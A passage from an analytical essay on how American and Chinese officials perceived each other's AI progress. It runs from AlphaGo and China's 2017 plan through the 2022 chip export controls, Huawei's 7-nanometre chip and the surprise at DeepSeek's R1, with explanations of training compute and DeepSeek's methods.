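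Strategic Computing fell far short of its aims, and much of its money went to the same rule-based approach that Japan was pursuing. But the spending still had some value. A research programme can be useful even if the rival's project fails, provided that it doesn't simply copy the rival. DARPA also funded speech recognition, computer vision and several designs of parallel computer. Some of the money went to Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers in the late 1980s trained a small neural network to steer a van using examples of human driving.

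## From AlphaGo to the chip controls: official beliefs about a rival's AI, 2016 to 2024

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

Many accounts credit a victory by AlphaGo, which also used neural networks, with alerting China's government to AI. In March 2016 the program, built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game played in China for thousands of years. Experts had expected this to take at least another decade, according to The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018). In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's best player. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.

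The plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives in English, sets goals for three dates:

| By | Goal | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, some technologies world-leading | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion (about $150 billion) | over 10 trillion |

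Ding (2018) estimated in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that the first target alone required the core industry to grow tenfold in three years. Ding also built an index of countries' AI potential from their chips, data, research and companies, on which China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33.

The drafters knew that China was behind. They ranked it second in the world for AI papers and patents, but admitted that it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. They were right to worry about chips, and five years later the United States restricted China's access to them. It is harder to judge how well the drafters foresaw which methods would work, because they backed so many, including swarm intelligence, brain-inspired intelligence and hybrids of people and machines. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) compare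 the plan to a letter to Santa and call it "not a moonshot".

*China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, comes close to saying that the shock of AlphaGo caused China's national AI strategy. It calls the match China's "Sputnik moment" and notes that the strategy followed only a year later. The investor Kai-Fu Lee also uses the phrase "Sputnik moment" in a book excerpt published by Asia Society, but he is describing the mood in Beijing's technology district, not in the government.

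There is little direct evidence. Most of it comes from two professors who had advised the government on AI and told The New York Times that the Go defeats played a role. The newspaper did not name them, as Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* points out. Ding also reports that they spoke of a "Sputnik moment", but his source is the same New York Times article, so his report is not independent evidence.

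Much of the plan also predates the match. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed large state investment in AI in 2015, and The Diplomat notes that the plan resembles his proposal. The government's "Internet Plus" initiative, which Ding describes as tightly linked to AI, dates from the same year. In July 2016, four months after Lee Sedol lost, the government announced 15 scientific megaprojects that did not include AI. The government added it only in February 2017, on a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering. If the match had transformed official thinking at once, AI would probably have been on the first list, unless officials had settled that list before the match.

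The science ministry had its own reasons to promote AI. Triolo and Webster, in their part of the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, think the plan came from a ministry that was losing influence and tied AI to nearly all its other programmes. Creemers also points to domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. AlphaGo probably brought the plan forward and gave it higher priority. It was most useful to people who already wanted the money, as Japan's Fifth Generation project had been in Washington.

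### ChatGPT

The evidence that ChatGPT changed official views is better. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous quantities of text to generate new text. Chinese engineers already knew the technique, and Huawei had trained a large language model called PanGu-α in 2021. But China's leaders had not made such systems a priority. Heide writes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the 2017 plan and its successors rarely mention general systems.

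In February 2023 China's science minister, Wang Zhigang, said that ethical concerns should not limit technologies like ChatGPT too much, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. On 5 March, at the opening of the annual legislative session, he said that ChatGPT's ability to deliver results in real time was "very difficult to achieve" and that whether China could match OpenAI was a matter of "wait and see", according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s ‘two sessions’ 2023* (2023). In April the internet regulator set out rules that would require AI products to pass security reviews and conform to official ideology, according to the East Asian Institute's *China's response to ChatGPT* (2023).

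Late that month the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. No published summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted this before. The phrase can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that at least matches people at all cognitive tasks, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which ChatGPT arguably was already. Jiang and Feng translated it as "AGI" in *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*, as did ChinaTalk in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*. Heide, who set out the possible translations, preferred "general artificial intelligence". Later American arguments about whether Beijing was racing toward human-level AI were partly about this phrase.

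Beijing's city government, home to many of the country's leading AI companies, followed within weeks with detailed measures. City officials called the need for compute "urgent" and planned to pool and subsidise it for teams building large models, and to borrow more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Heide reads these documents as a clear shift toward the methods of OpenAI and DeepMind. The shift came within six months of ChatGPT's release and concerned the same kind of system, which makes a causal link much easier to believe than in AlphaGo's case. It also came about six months after Washington had begun to restrict the compute those methods need.

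### The reasoning behind the October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. The officials who designed the policy believed that AI capability follows compute, and that the United States could deny China the chips that supply it. The first belief comes from the way developers train large models:

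training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × training time

Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips that can each perform 300 trillion operations a second but in practice run at 40% of that speed. In 100 days they would perform about 10²⁵ operations, roughly half of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. With chips a quarter as fast, the lab would need either 40,000 chips or more than a year to do the same computation. The chips must also exchange data constantly during training, so slow connections between them would reduce their speed to less than 40% of the maximum.

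A rival can make up for worse chips by using more of them, so a ban on the best chips works only if the rival also can't make or buy enough of the worse ones.

Much of the expert work came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre Jason Matheny founded at Georgetown University in 2019. One of its scholars, Ben Buchanan, argued in 2020 that policymakers should think of machine learning as a combination of algorithms, data and computing power. Another, Saif Khan, traced the supply chain for advanced chips, showed how few countries make the equipment needed to produce them, and recommended restricting the sale of that equipment. Matheny, Buchanan, Khan and their colleague Tarun Chhabra all went to work for the Biden White House.

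In the spring of 2022 Chhabra and Matheny took the idea to Alan Estevez, the new head of export controls at the Commerce Department, according to the WIRED article *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*. Some of the specialists had become officials and could act on their own model of the field, which is unusual among the cases so far. Eisenhower, for example, had to weigh what rocket specialists told him.

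The United States had traditionally tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He later described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", which the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* contrasts with rules that covered the entire supply chain for AI chips.

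The rules had four parts, each of which closed a way around another, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China. If the United States had only banned those sales, the money would have gone to Chinese chip designers, who were perhaps a year behind Nvidia, according to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. The rules therefore also barred any factory in the world that used American software or equipment, as all advanced factories did, from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers. They restricted sales of advanced manufacturing equipment to stop China from making the chips at home, and sales of components to stop it from building that equipment.

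The controls covered AI chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The connection-speed threshold was meant to exempt chips for games consoles, which don't need to work together in thousands. For processors, the equipment rules covered factories working at roughly the 16-nanometre generation or better (a smaller number means more transistors in the same space). Other limits applied to memory chips.

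The ban covered all of China because a narrower one had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. The centres bought them through shell companies and kept building some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

The rule had an obvious weakness because it restricted only chips that exceeded both limits. Nvidia soon offered China the A800, which had the same processing speed as the restricted A100 but connections of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. DeepSeek used a later chip designed the same way, the H800, for the models that surprised Washington in 2025. The Commerce Department dropped the connection-speed test in October 2023. Its officials had been right that connection speed matters, but had overestimated how much a one-third cut would hurt.

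The Beijing city documents are good evidence that the first half of the underlying model was accurate, since officials who had no wish to make American policy look effective described a serious shortage of compute within eight months. The evidence on whether the United States could keep chips out is more mixed. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* recounts a case in which three men allegedly used false pretences to buy $390 million worth of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips and had them shipped to Malaysia. Chinese factories had also been stockpiling equipment before the rules took effect.

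The model left out how Chinese researchers would respond. When compute is scarce, methods that save it become more valuable, so more people work on them. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research shifted toward compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them with less compute. They also counted how often programmers copied the code of language-model projects to work on it. Around major American policy announcements, the weekly rate rose by 0.143 copies per project for those associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. These are correlations, and some of the shift would have happened anyway because efficiency saves everyone money. But if the controls caused part of it, they led Chinese labs to get more out of each unit of compute while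 reducing how much they had.

By near the end of Biden's term, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary whose department ran the controls, had come to doubt them. She told The Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that the controls were "speed bumps", according to *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*.

### Huawei's phone, August 2023

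Raimondo was visiting China on 29 August 2023 when Huawei, a company under American sanctions since 2019, began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that the phone's processor was a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The chip was two generations more advanced than the 14-nanometre production that the 2022 controls were meant to end.

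Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. The best machines for this use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and pressure from the first Trump administration had kept them out of China. SMIC had to use the previous generation of machines, whose deep ultraviolet (DUV) light has a longer wavelength and therefore prints coarser patterns. A standard formula gives the narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure:

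line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and k depends on the process. For the best DUV machines the wavelength is 193 nanometres, the aperture is 1.35, and k can't go much below 0.27. This gives lines about 39 nanometres wide. With gaps of the same width between them, the lines repeat every 77 nanometres or so. A 7-nanometre chip needs some lines to repeat about every 40. (The "7" no longer refers to the size of anything on the chip.)

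One solution is to print the pattern in several passes. A factory can print every other line, etch those into the wafer, then shift the mask pattern slightly and print the lines in between. Each exposure stays within the machine's limit, but the finished lines are twice as close together. Another method is to coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two narrow lines where there was one. Repeating this doubles the density again.

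But every extra pass takes time on an expensive machine and can misplace a line by a few nanometres, ruining the chip. If, for illustration, each of 20 extra steps spoiled 3% of the chips, only 54% would survive. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a House committee that the technique severely reduces the share of working chips and raises the cost of each.

All of this was public in 2023. The Taiwanese company TSMC had used DUV machines to make its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018. In July 2022, three months before the controls, TechInsights reported that SMIC was already making a 7-nanometre chip for mining bitcoin. Yet CSIS's otherwise detailed analysis that October still described SMIC as having only just reached mass production at 14 nanometres. A bitcoin chip is small and simple, so it was reasonable to doubt that SMIC could make a phone processor,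 but much less reasonable to assume that it couldn't.

American officials reacted cautiously. Sullivan declined to comment on the chip until the government knew more. On 19 September Raimondo told a House committee that there was no evidence China could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale", according to Delaney in *China’s adoption of AI isn’t as great as Washington fears*. Her distinction was sensible, because the controls were meant to limit China's aggregate compute, which depends on how many good chips its factories produce, and one phone model reveals little about that. But a phone sells in the millions, so Huawei must have expected far more chips than a few sample wafers would yield.

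The phone was weak evidence that the controls had failed, since SMIC had most likely used machines it bought before the controls took effect. It was stronger evidence against the belief that China couldn't get past 14 nanometres without EUV, but anyone who knew TSMC's history already had no reason to believe that. The phone mainly surprised people who hadn't followed chip manufacturing, and Langan Riekhof and Lin later found a similar pattern with DeepSeek's R1.

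### Innovation and diffusion

On the day Raimondo answered questions about the phone, Jeffrey Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Washington was overrating China. His written testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), distinguishes a country's capacity for innovation, or making breakthroughs first, from its capacity for diffusion, or spreading new technology through its economy. American analysts mostly cited research spending, scientific papers and patents, all of which measure innovation. Ding pointed out that the committee's 2022 report on protecting American innovation used "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times and never mentioned "diffusion" or "adoption".

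He took the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a widely used ranking of countries, and sorted them into the two kinds. China nearly matched the United States on innovation but was far behind on diffusion:

| Indicator | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average world rank on innovation indicators, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank on diffusion indicators, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
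| World rank for access to and use of information technology, 2017 | 83 | 16 |
| Firms using cloud computing, 2018 | less than half the US rate | over 85% |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |

He argues that analysts had overrated Soviet technology in the same way. Soviet science was impressive in the 1970s, but the country was poor at getting inventions into ordinary factories, and its economy fell behind.

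The argument has limits. It concerns long-run economic growth, and Ding told the senators that it had less bearing on military power or control of supply chains, both of which matter a great deal to an intelligence committee. A state can use one very capable model for cyberattacks even if its small businesses still keep paper accounts. Several of the indicators were also three to six years old, a long time in a country that was digitising quickly, and none of them measured the use of AI itself.

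In the same testimony, Ding made a separate claim about innovation rather than diffusion. Quoting an article he had written with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, he said that China trailed its competitors in large language models by "years, not months". He attributed the gap to China's reliance on foreign breakthroughs, its censorship, a shortage of good Chinese text for training, and chips. Of the Chinese models that he and Xiao had studied, 17 used Nvidia's chips and only three used Chinese ones. Ding could be wrong about the gap and still right about diffusion, because the gap could change within a year or two if Chinese labs found better methods, while technology takes much longer to spread through an economy.

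He recommended that the government keep calm and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional agency that lawmakers had closed in 1995. Its advice on Japan had been more measured than most.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, took nearly the opposite view. Its first recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. The government would sign long contracts with leading AI and data-centre companies and give their orders the highest defence priority.

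Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's long report for support for this claim and wrote that he found none. The best public evidence was probably the Politburo's statement of April 2023, together with the Beijing city measures. But the Politburo's phrase may only have meant systems like ChatGPT, and one sentence in a meeting summary is weak evidence of a crash programme. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI, as American companies do, but this reveals little about what the state is funding.

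Other critics thought the project would be dangerous even if the commission was right about China. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in March 2025 that Beijing would be more likely to sabotage an American project to build an AI that could dominate China than to let it go ahead. They said a huge, publicly announced project would be an easy target.

Two commissioners defended the recommendation at a think-tank event in May 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). Michael Kuiken put the cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. He cited DeepSeek's recent success as evidence that China was doing better than Americans thought and said, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." He responded to fears of setting off an arms race by saying that one was already under way.

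Kuiken was right that outsiders can't see unreleased models and that Americans had underestimated DeepSeek. But DeepSeek is an odd example of hidden strength, because it had published its methods and released its model for anyone to download. He also said that Americans should assume hidden capability "at all times". Someone who assumes this will be alarmed by a visible Chinese success but won't be reassured if there isn't one. Air Force intelligence reasoned the same way about Soviet missiles in 1960, when each empty site could mean that the missiles were somewhere else. The commission's recommendation also depended on what Beijing intended, and a strong Chinese lab is evidence of ability rather than intent.

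The evidence since then mostly supports the critics on that question. In April 2025 Xi Jinping led the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018 and told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications", in CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The Chinese scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, contrasts an American quest for "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, with a Chinese preference for specialised systems that bring practical returns.

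Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve industries and services. He mainly cited what the state promotes, which is AI in factories, hospitals and schools, and above all robots. Robots are a priority in the latest five-year plan and a target for a new $138 billion state-backed investment fund. A government with these priorities agrees with Ding that diffusion is important. Chan also compared spending. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than twenty times the upper end of Kuiken's estimate for the whole Manhattan Project.

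Chan thinks China has a programme resembling the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to make chips without foreign help. He attributes its urgency to American policy, first the sanctions on Huawei and then the chip controls of 2022 and 2023.

China could have a secret programme despite its public priorities, and a government that wants useful AI may end up close to AGI if its companies keep improving their models. Beijing could also change its mind as quickly as it did after ChatGPT. These are good reasons to keep watching China's largest data centres, where a crash programme would be hard to hide. But the commission needed to show that a race for AGI had already begun in 2024 before asking Congress to win it, and these possibilities don't show that.

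### How far ahead Americans thought they were

While the commission was preparing its report, prominent people were describing the American lead as comfortable. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said that China was probably two years behind the top American models. In May Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a national commission on AI, put the lead at two or three years. Tsai's figure deserves somewhat more weight, because he had no commercial reason to make his company look slow. Both men were giving their impressions in interviews, and no published measurement supported their estimates.

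Their estimates were already hard to reconcile with models that anyone could test. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a two-year lead meant that no Chinese lab should have matched it before March 2025. In September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4, Alibaba released its open-weight Qwen 2.5 models, the largest of which equalled or beat the original GPT-4 on several common benchmarks. However, benchmarks can overstate a newer model's ability, and American labs had released better models in the meantime. In November 2024, two months before R1, Schmidt told an audience at Harvard that he was shocked by how far China had caught up, because he had thought the chip restrictions would hold it back.

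## DeepSeek R1, January 2025: who was surprised and why

In November 2024, the same month Schmidt told his Harvard audience he was shocked, DeepSeek put a preview of a new model on its website. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, it released the finished model, R1, for anyone to download, along with a paper explaining the training. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek reported that R1 beat o1 on several benchmarks. A week after R1's release, American technology shares fell sharply.

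### What was public before R1

DeepSeek had left plenty of evidence in the open. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article on how the intelligence agencies performed, traces the lab back to Chinese press profiles from 2023. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a technical paper about merging DeepSeek's models, dates the main releases. With DeepSeek's own papers and announcements, the record looks like this:

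| Date | What was public |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The hedge fund High-Flyer founds DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Chinese profiles describe its aim of reaching AGI and its 1,950-square-metre office in Beijing's technology district |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, then the strongest open-weight model of its type |
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng, the founder, tells a Chinese news site that the ban on advanced chips is a bigger problem for him than money |
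| August 2024 | A paper describes High-Flyer's computer with 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which the fund bought before the 2022 controls |
| 20 November 2024 | A preview of the reasoning model, R1-Lite, ten weeks after OpenAI's preview of o1 |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, with a technical report that gives its training cost and mentions the R1 series |

SemiAnalysis, an American firm that studies chips and AI, had also published several pieces about the lab.

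Very few labs in the world could have produced V2 or the reasoning preview, so by late November DeepSeek deserved attention for its results alone. The other evidence was much weaker. In 2023 many Chinese start-ups had large offices and talked about AGI, so an analyst who flagged DeepSeek for those reasons would have had to flag dozens of others. DeepSeek's location also did little to distinguish it, because Hangzhou has many AI companies, including Alibaba. The Cipher Brief suggests that analysts who followed Chinese AI policy would have known to watch the city's companies, because Hangzhou reimburses AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year for compute, but that subsidy was not a reason to pick out DeepSeek among them.

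### How DeepSeek made V3 and R1

DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model further. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the company built V3 with unusually little compute.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. Most layers of the network contain 256 small networks, the "experts", and a router picks eight of them for each token. A shared expert also processes every token. A common rule of thumb shows how much this saves:

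training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If V3 had used all its parameters for every token, training would have taken 18 times as many operations. (Such a model would also have been more capable, so the real saving is smaller.)

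The design works badly if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. DeepSeek dealt with this by adding a small adjustment to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert had too much work and raising it when it had too little.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where most labs used 16 bits. Shorter numbers take up less memory and are faster to move and multiply. But eight bits can represent only 256 values, which makes rounding errors larger, so the engineers kept the more sensitive steps at higher precision. They reported being the first to show that 8-bit training worked for so large a model.

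DeepSeek's other savings came from what Langan Riekhof and Lin call hardware-aware software, meaning software tailored to the strengths and weaknesses of a particular chip. The H800, like the A800 before it, calculates at full speed but has slow connections to other chips. This is a serious handicap for a mixture of experts, because the experts are on different chips and every token has to travel between them. DeepSeek arranged the work so that a chip calculates on one batch of data while it exchanges another, and the slow connections then cause almost no delay. If a step needs 10 milliseconds of calculation and 8 of communication, for example, it takes 18 milliseconds to do one after the other but only 10 to do both at once.

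To turn V3 into a reasoning model, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero. The researchers gave it problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with one correct result or programming tasks with test cases. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a simple program rewarded those that were correct and in the right format. Training then compared each answer with the others in its group:

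score = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the four correct ones. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

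During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer answers and go back over its steps without being shown how. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the researchers added thousands of readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and training on ordinary tasks such as writing.

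The method needs few human-written solutions and far less compute than training the underlying model. A lab that already had V3 could therefore catch up in reasoning within months, even if it had needed years to build V3. Ding estimated "years, not months" in 2023, before anyone had shown that the method worked.

### The $5.6 million figure

For the cost of V3, DeepSeek multiplied the hours its H800 chips had worked by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

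| Stage of training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek said that its published cost covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and data, and is calculated as if DeepSeek had rented its chips. Buying the 2,048 H800s used for the training would have cost about $61 million at, say, $30,000 each. In the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival*, the computer scientist Martin Vechev argued that the real cost was many times higher than the published one, because a lab has to run such training, or variations of it, many times before it has a good model.

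People often mistakenly quoted this figure as the cost of R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at about $294,000, which also left out the experiments.

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had made up the number, but anyone could check whether it was plausible. DeepSeek said the main training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in the training by that gives about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. An H800 can do roughly 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 on the chips it described while running them at only about a third of their 16-bit speed. This calculation doesn't show how many other chips it used for experiments.

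The $6 million figure sounded so low partly because people had little to compare it with. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, makes this point in TBPN Digest's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson, export control failures* (2025). American labs keep their training costs private, so people compared it with the $100 million that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had given for GPT-4, although the two numbers measure different things and GPT-4 was nearly two years old. Dario Amodei, the head of the American lab Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of similar strength to V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and he favours export controls, but even by his figure DeepSeek's model was several times cheaper, which is a real achievement, though a much smaller one than the headlines suggested.

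### From underestimate to overreaction

DeepSeek's cost table for V3 had been public for a month, and R1 for a week, when markets reacted on Monday 27 January. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, put the loss on American shares at more than $1 trillion. Nvidia alone lost nearly $600 billion. The reaction came after DeepSeek's free app had become enormously popular and people who didn't read technical reports had heard of the company.

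In *DeepSeek*, Froman (2025) collected comments that week from fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations. He attributes the panic to investors' fear that if a Chinese start-up could match Silicon Valley using mostly weaker chips, then Nvidia and the whole American AI industry were overvalued. But a company with a hundred thousand chips can also use DeepSeek's methods to get more out of every chip. Reasoning models also need a lot of compute to run. Late in R1-Zero's training, a single answer could be 65,536 tokens long, roughly half a novel. Share prices recovered part of their losses within the week.

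The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment", which Columbia Journalism Review treats as typical of the alarm about Chinese competition. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the National Security Council was looking into the security implications and that the Biden administration had "sat on its hands" while China developed the program. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) pointed out that Biden had introduced the chip controls. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, said DeepSeek might have used distillation to copy American models, according to The Nightly's *Trump’s crypto tsar says IP theft possible in DeepSeek’s shock rise*.

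Rush Doshi, one of the fellows in Froman's collection, sorted the arguments about export controls into two camps. "Downplayers" said DeepSeek must have a secret supply of advanced chips, so the controls still mattered. "Hypers" said DeepSeek had shown it could manage without much compute, so the controls were a mistake. Someone who had believed that only huge chip stocks produce frontier models could easily have reacted either way to R1, by keeping that belief and assuming hidden chips, or by dropping it and concluding that chips hardly matter.

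Many Americans went from underestimating DeepSeek to overestimating it without changing their model of the field very much. They thought about chips and ignored efficiency until efficiency seemed to be all that mattered. Someone who thought of capability as the product of compute and efficiency had no need to make either mistake. DeepSeek had become much more efficient, and it would have done better still with more chips. Liang had said much the same when he complained about the chip ban. Adam Segal, another of the fellows, reported great national pride in China, along with lasting worries there about access to compute.

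### Who had followed the lab

The claim that R1 did not surprise AI researchers comes largely from one university. In a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast, the political scientist Amy Zegart described a meeting at Stanford's AI institute a couple of weeks after the news. She said DeepSeek "was not a surprise to any of the faculty in AI at Stanford", who had been following it for a couple of years, but that it had surprised markets and the CIA. Langan Riekhof and Lin also write that R1 did not shock most researchers, citing a discussion among faculty at the same institute that February. Both accounts date from after R1's release, so hindsight may have influenced them.

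Two other accounts offer some support for this. Elizabeth Economy, the podcast's host and a China specialist, recalled a meeting in southern California where R1 had surprised her and some of the other China specialists. The people there from AI companies were not surprised, because they had been tracking the lab. In Tech Policy Press' *DeepSeek Prompts a Rethink*, Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered both AI and China, said that training a model with far fewer resources was not technically surprising. Some China specialists had noticed DeepSeek by November 2024, when a newsletter on Chinese technology published a long English translation of Liang's July interview.

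But some of the people closest to the frontier were surprised. Katrina Mulligan, who handled OpenAI's relations with national security agencies, told a conference in June 2025 that her team had briefed senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, before the company released its first reasoning model. The team told them OpenAI believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 arrived about five months later, The Washington Times (2025) noted in its report on the talk.

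The forecast was accurate, but Mulligan said OpenAI hadn't expected the first lab to catch up to be Chinese. She called it a "jarring moment" for her company, its competitors and the government. If she remembers the briefing correctly, officials knew by the autumn of 2024 that somebody would probably match o1 early in the new year, but OpenAI had given them no reason to expect DeepSeek. The R1-Lite preview in November should have alerted them to that possibility.

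Researchers could have known that DeepSeek was a very good lab and still not have expected it to be the first to reproduce o1. This probably explains most of the disagreement between Stanford and OpenAI. Very few of the witnesses on either side had predicted which lab would do it or when.

Officials' accounts are harder to interpret, partly because the administration changed on the day R1 was released. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, according to The Cipher Brief. Biden's officials were in office when V3 came out, and Trump's had been in office for a week when the market fell. The new administration also had an obvious reason to present DeepSeek as something its predecessor had missed.

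In his last days as national security adviser, Jake Sullivan gave an interview that Axios published on 18 January as *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He warned that the next few years would decide whether China or America prevailed in AI, and spoke of protecting America's early lead. The published version doesn't mention DeepSeek, though its V3 model had been out for three weeks. This is only weak evidence that he was unaware of it, since he was talking about the next few years and hardly any company's model came up.

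Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, had helped design the chip controls and was among the officials best able to understand DeepSeek's papers. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he said that in 2021 he was convinced compute was important but couldn't prove it, and that events had since proved him right. He also said he would have liked to use the stricter chip limits of 2023 from the beginning, which would have kept the H800 out of China. He knows the policy better than almost anyone, but he is judging his own work. Being right about compute also doesn't show that he foresaw a lab with a few thousand weakened chips getting this close. If officials like him were tracking DeepSeek, there should be evidence of it in memoranda from 2024, which the government has not published.

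What the intelligence agencies knew also remains classified. The Cipher Brief mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024, and concludes that at least a few national security staff knew of it early. But their use of the chatbot doesn't show that anyone had assessed the lab behind it. The article also infers from policymakers' surprise that the agencies gave no proper warning. Betts found, however, that leaders often dismiss warnings, so their surprise doesn't show whether anyone warned them.

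### Four explanations

Langan Riekhof and Lin blame the surprise on too little contact between officials and the university and industry researchers who had a more accurate picture, but they offer no evidence of how often the two groups met. Their explanation is plausible for intelligence analysts. According to The Cipher Brief, analysts must go through burdensome bureaucratic procedures before contacting people in American industry, because the agencies treat such conversations as intelligence collection.

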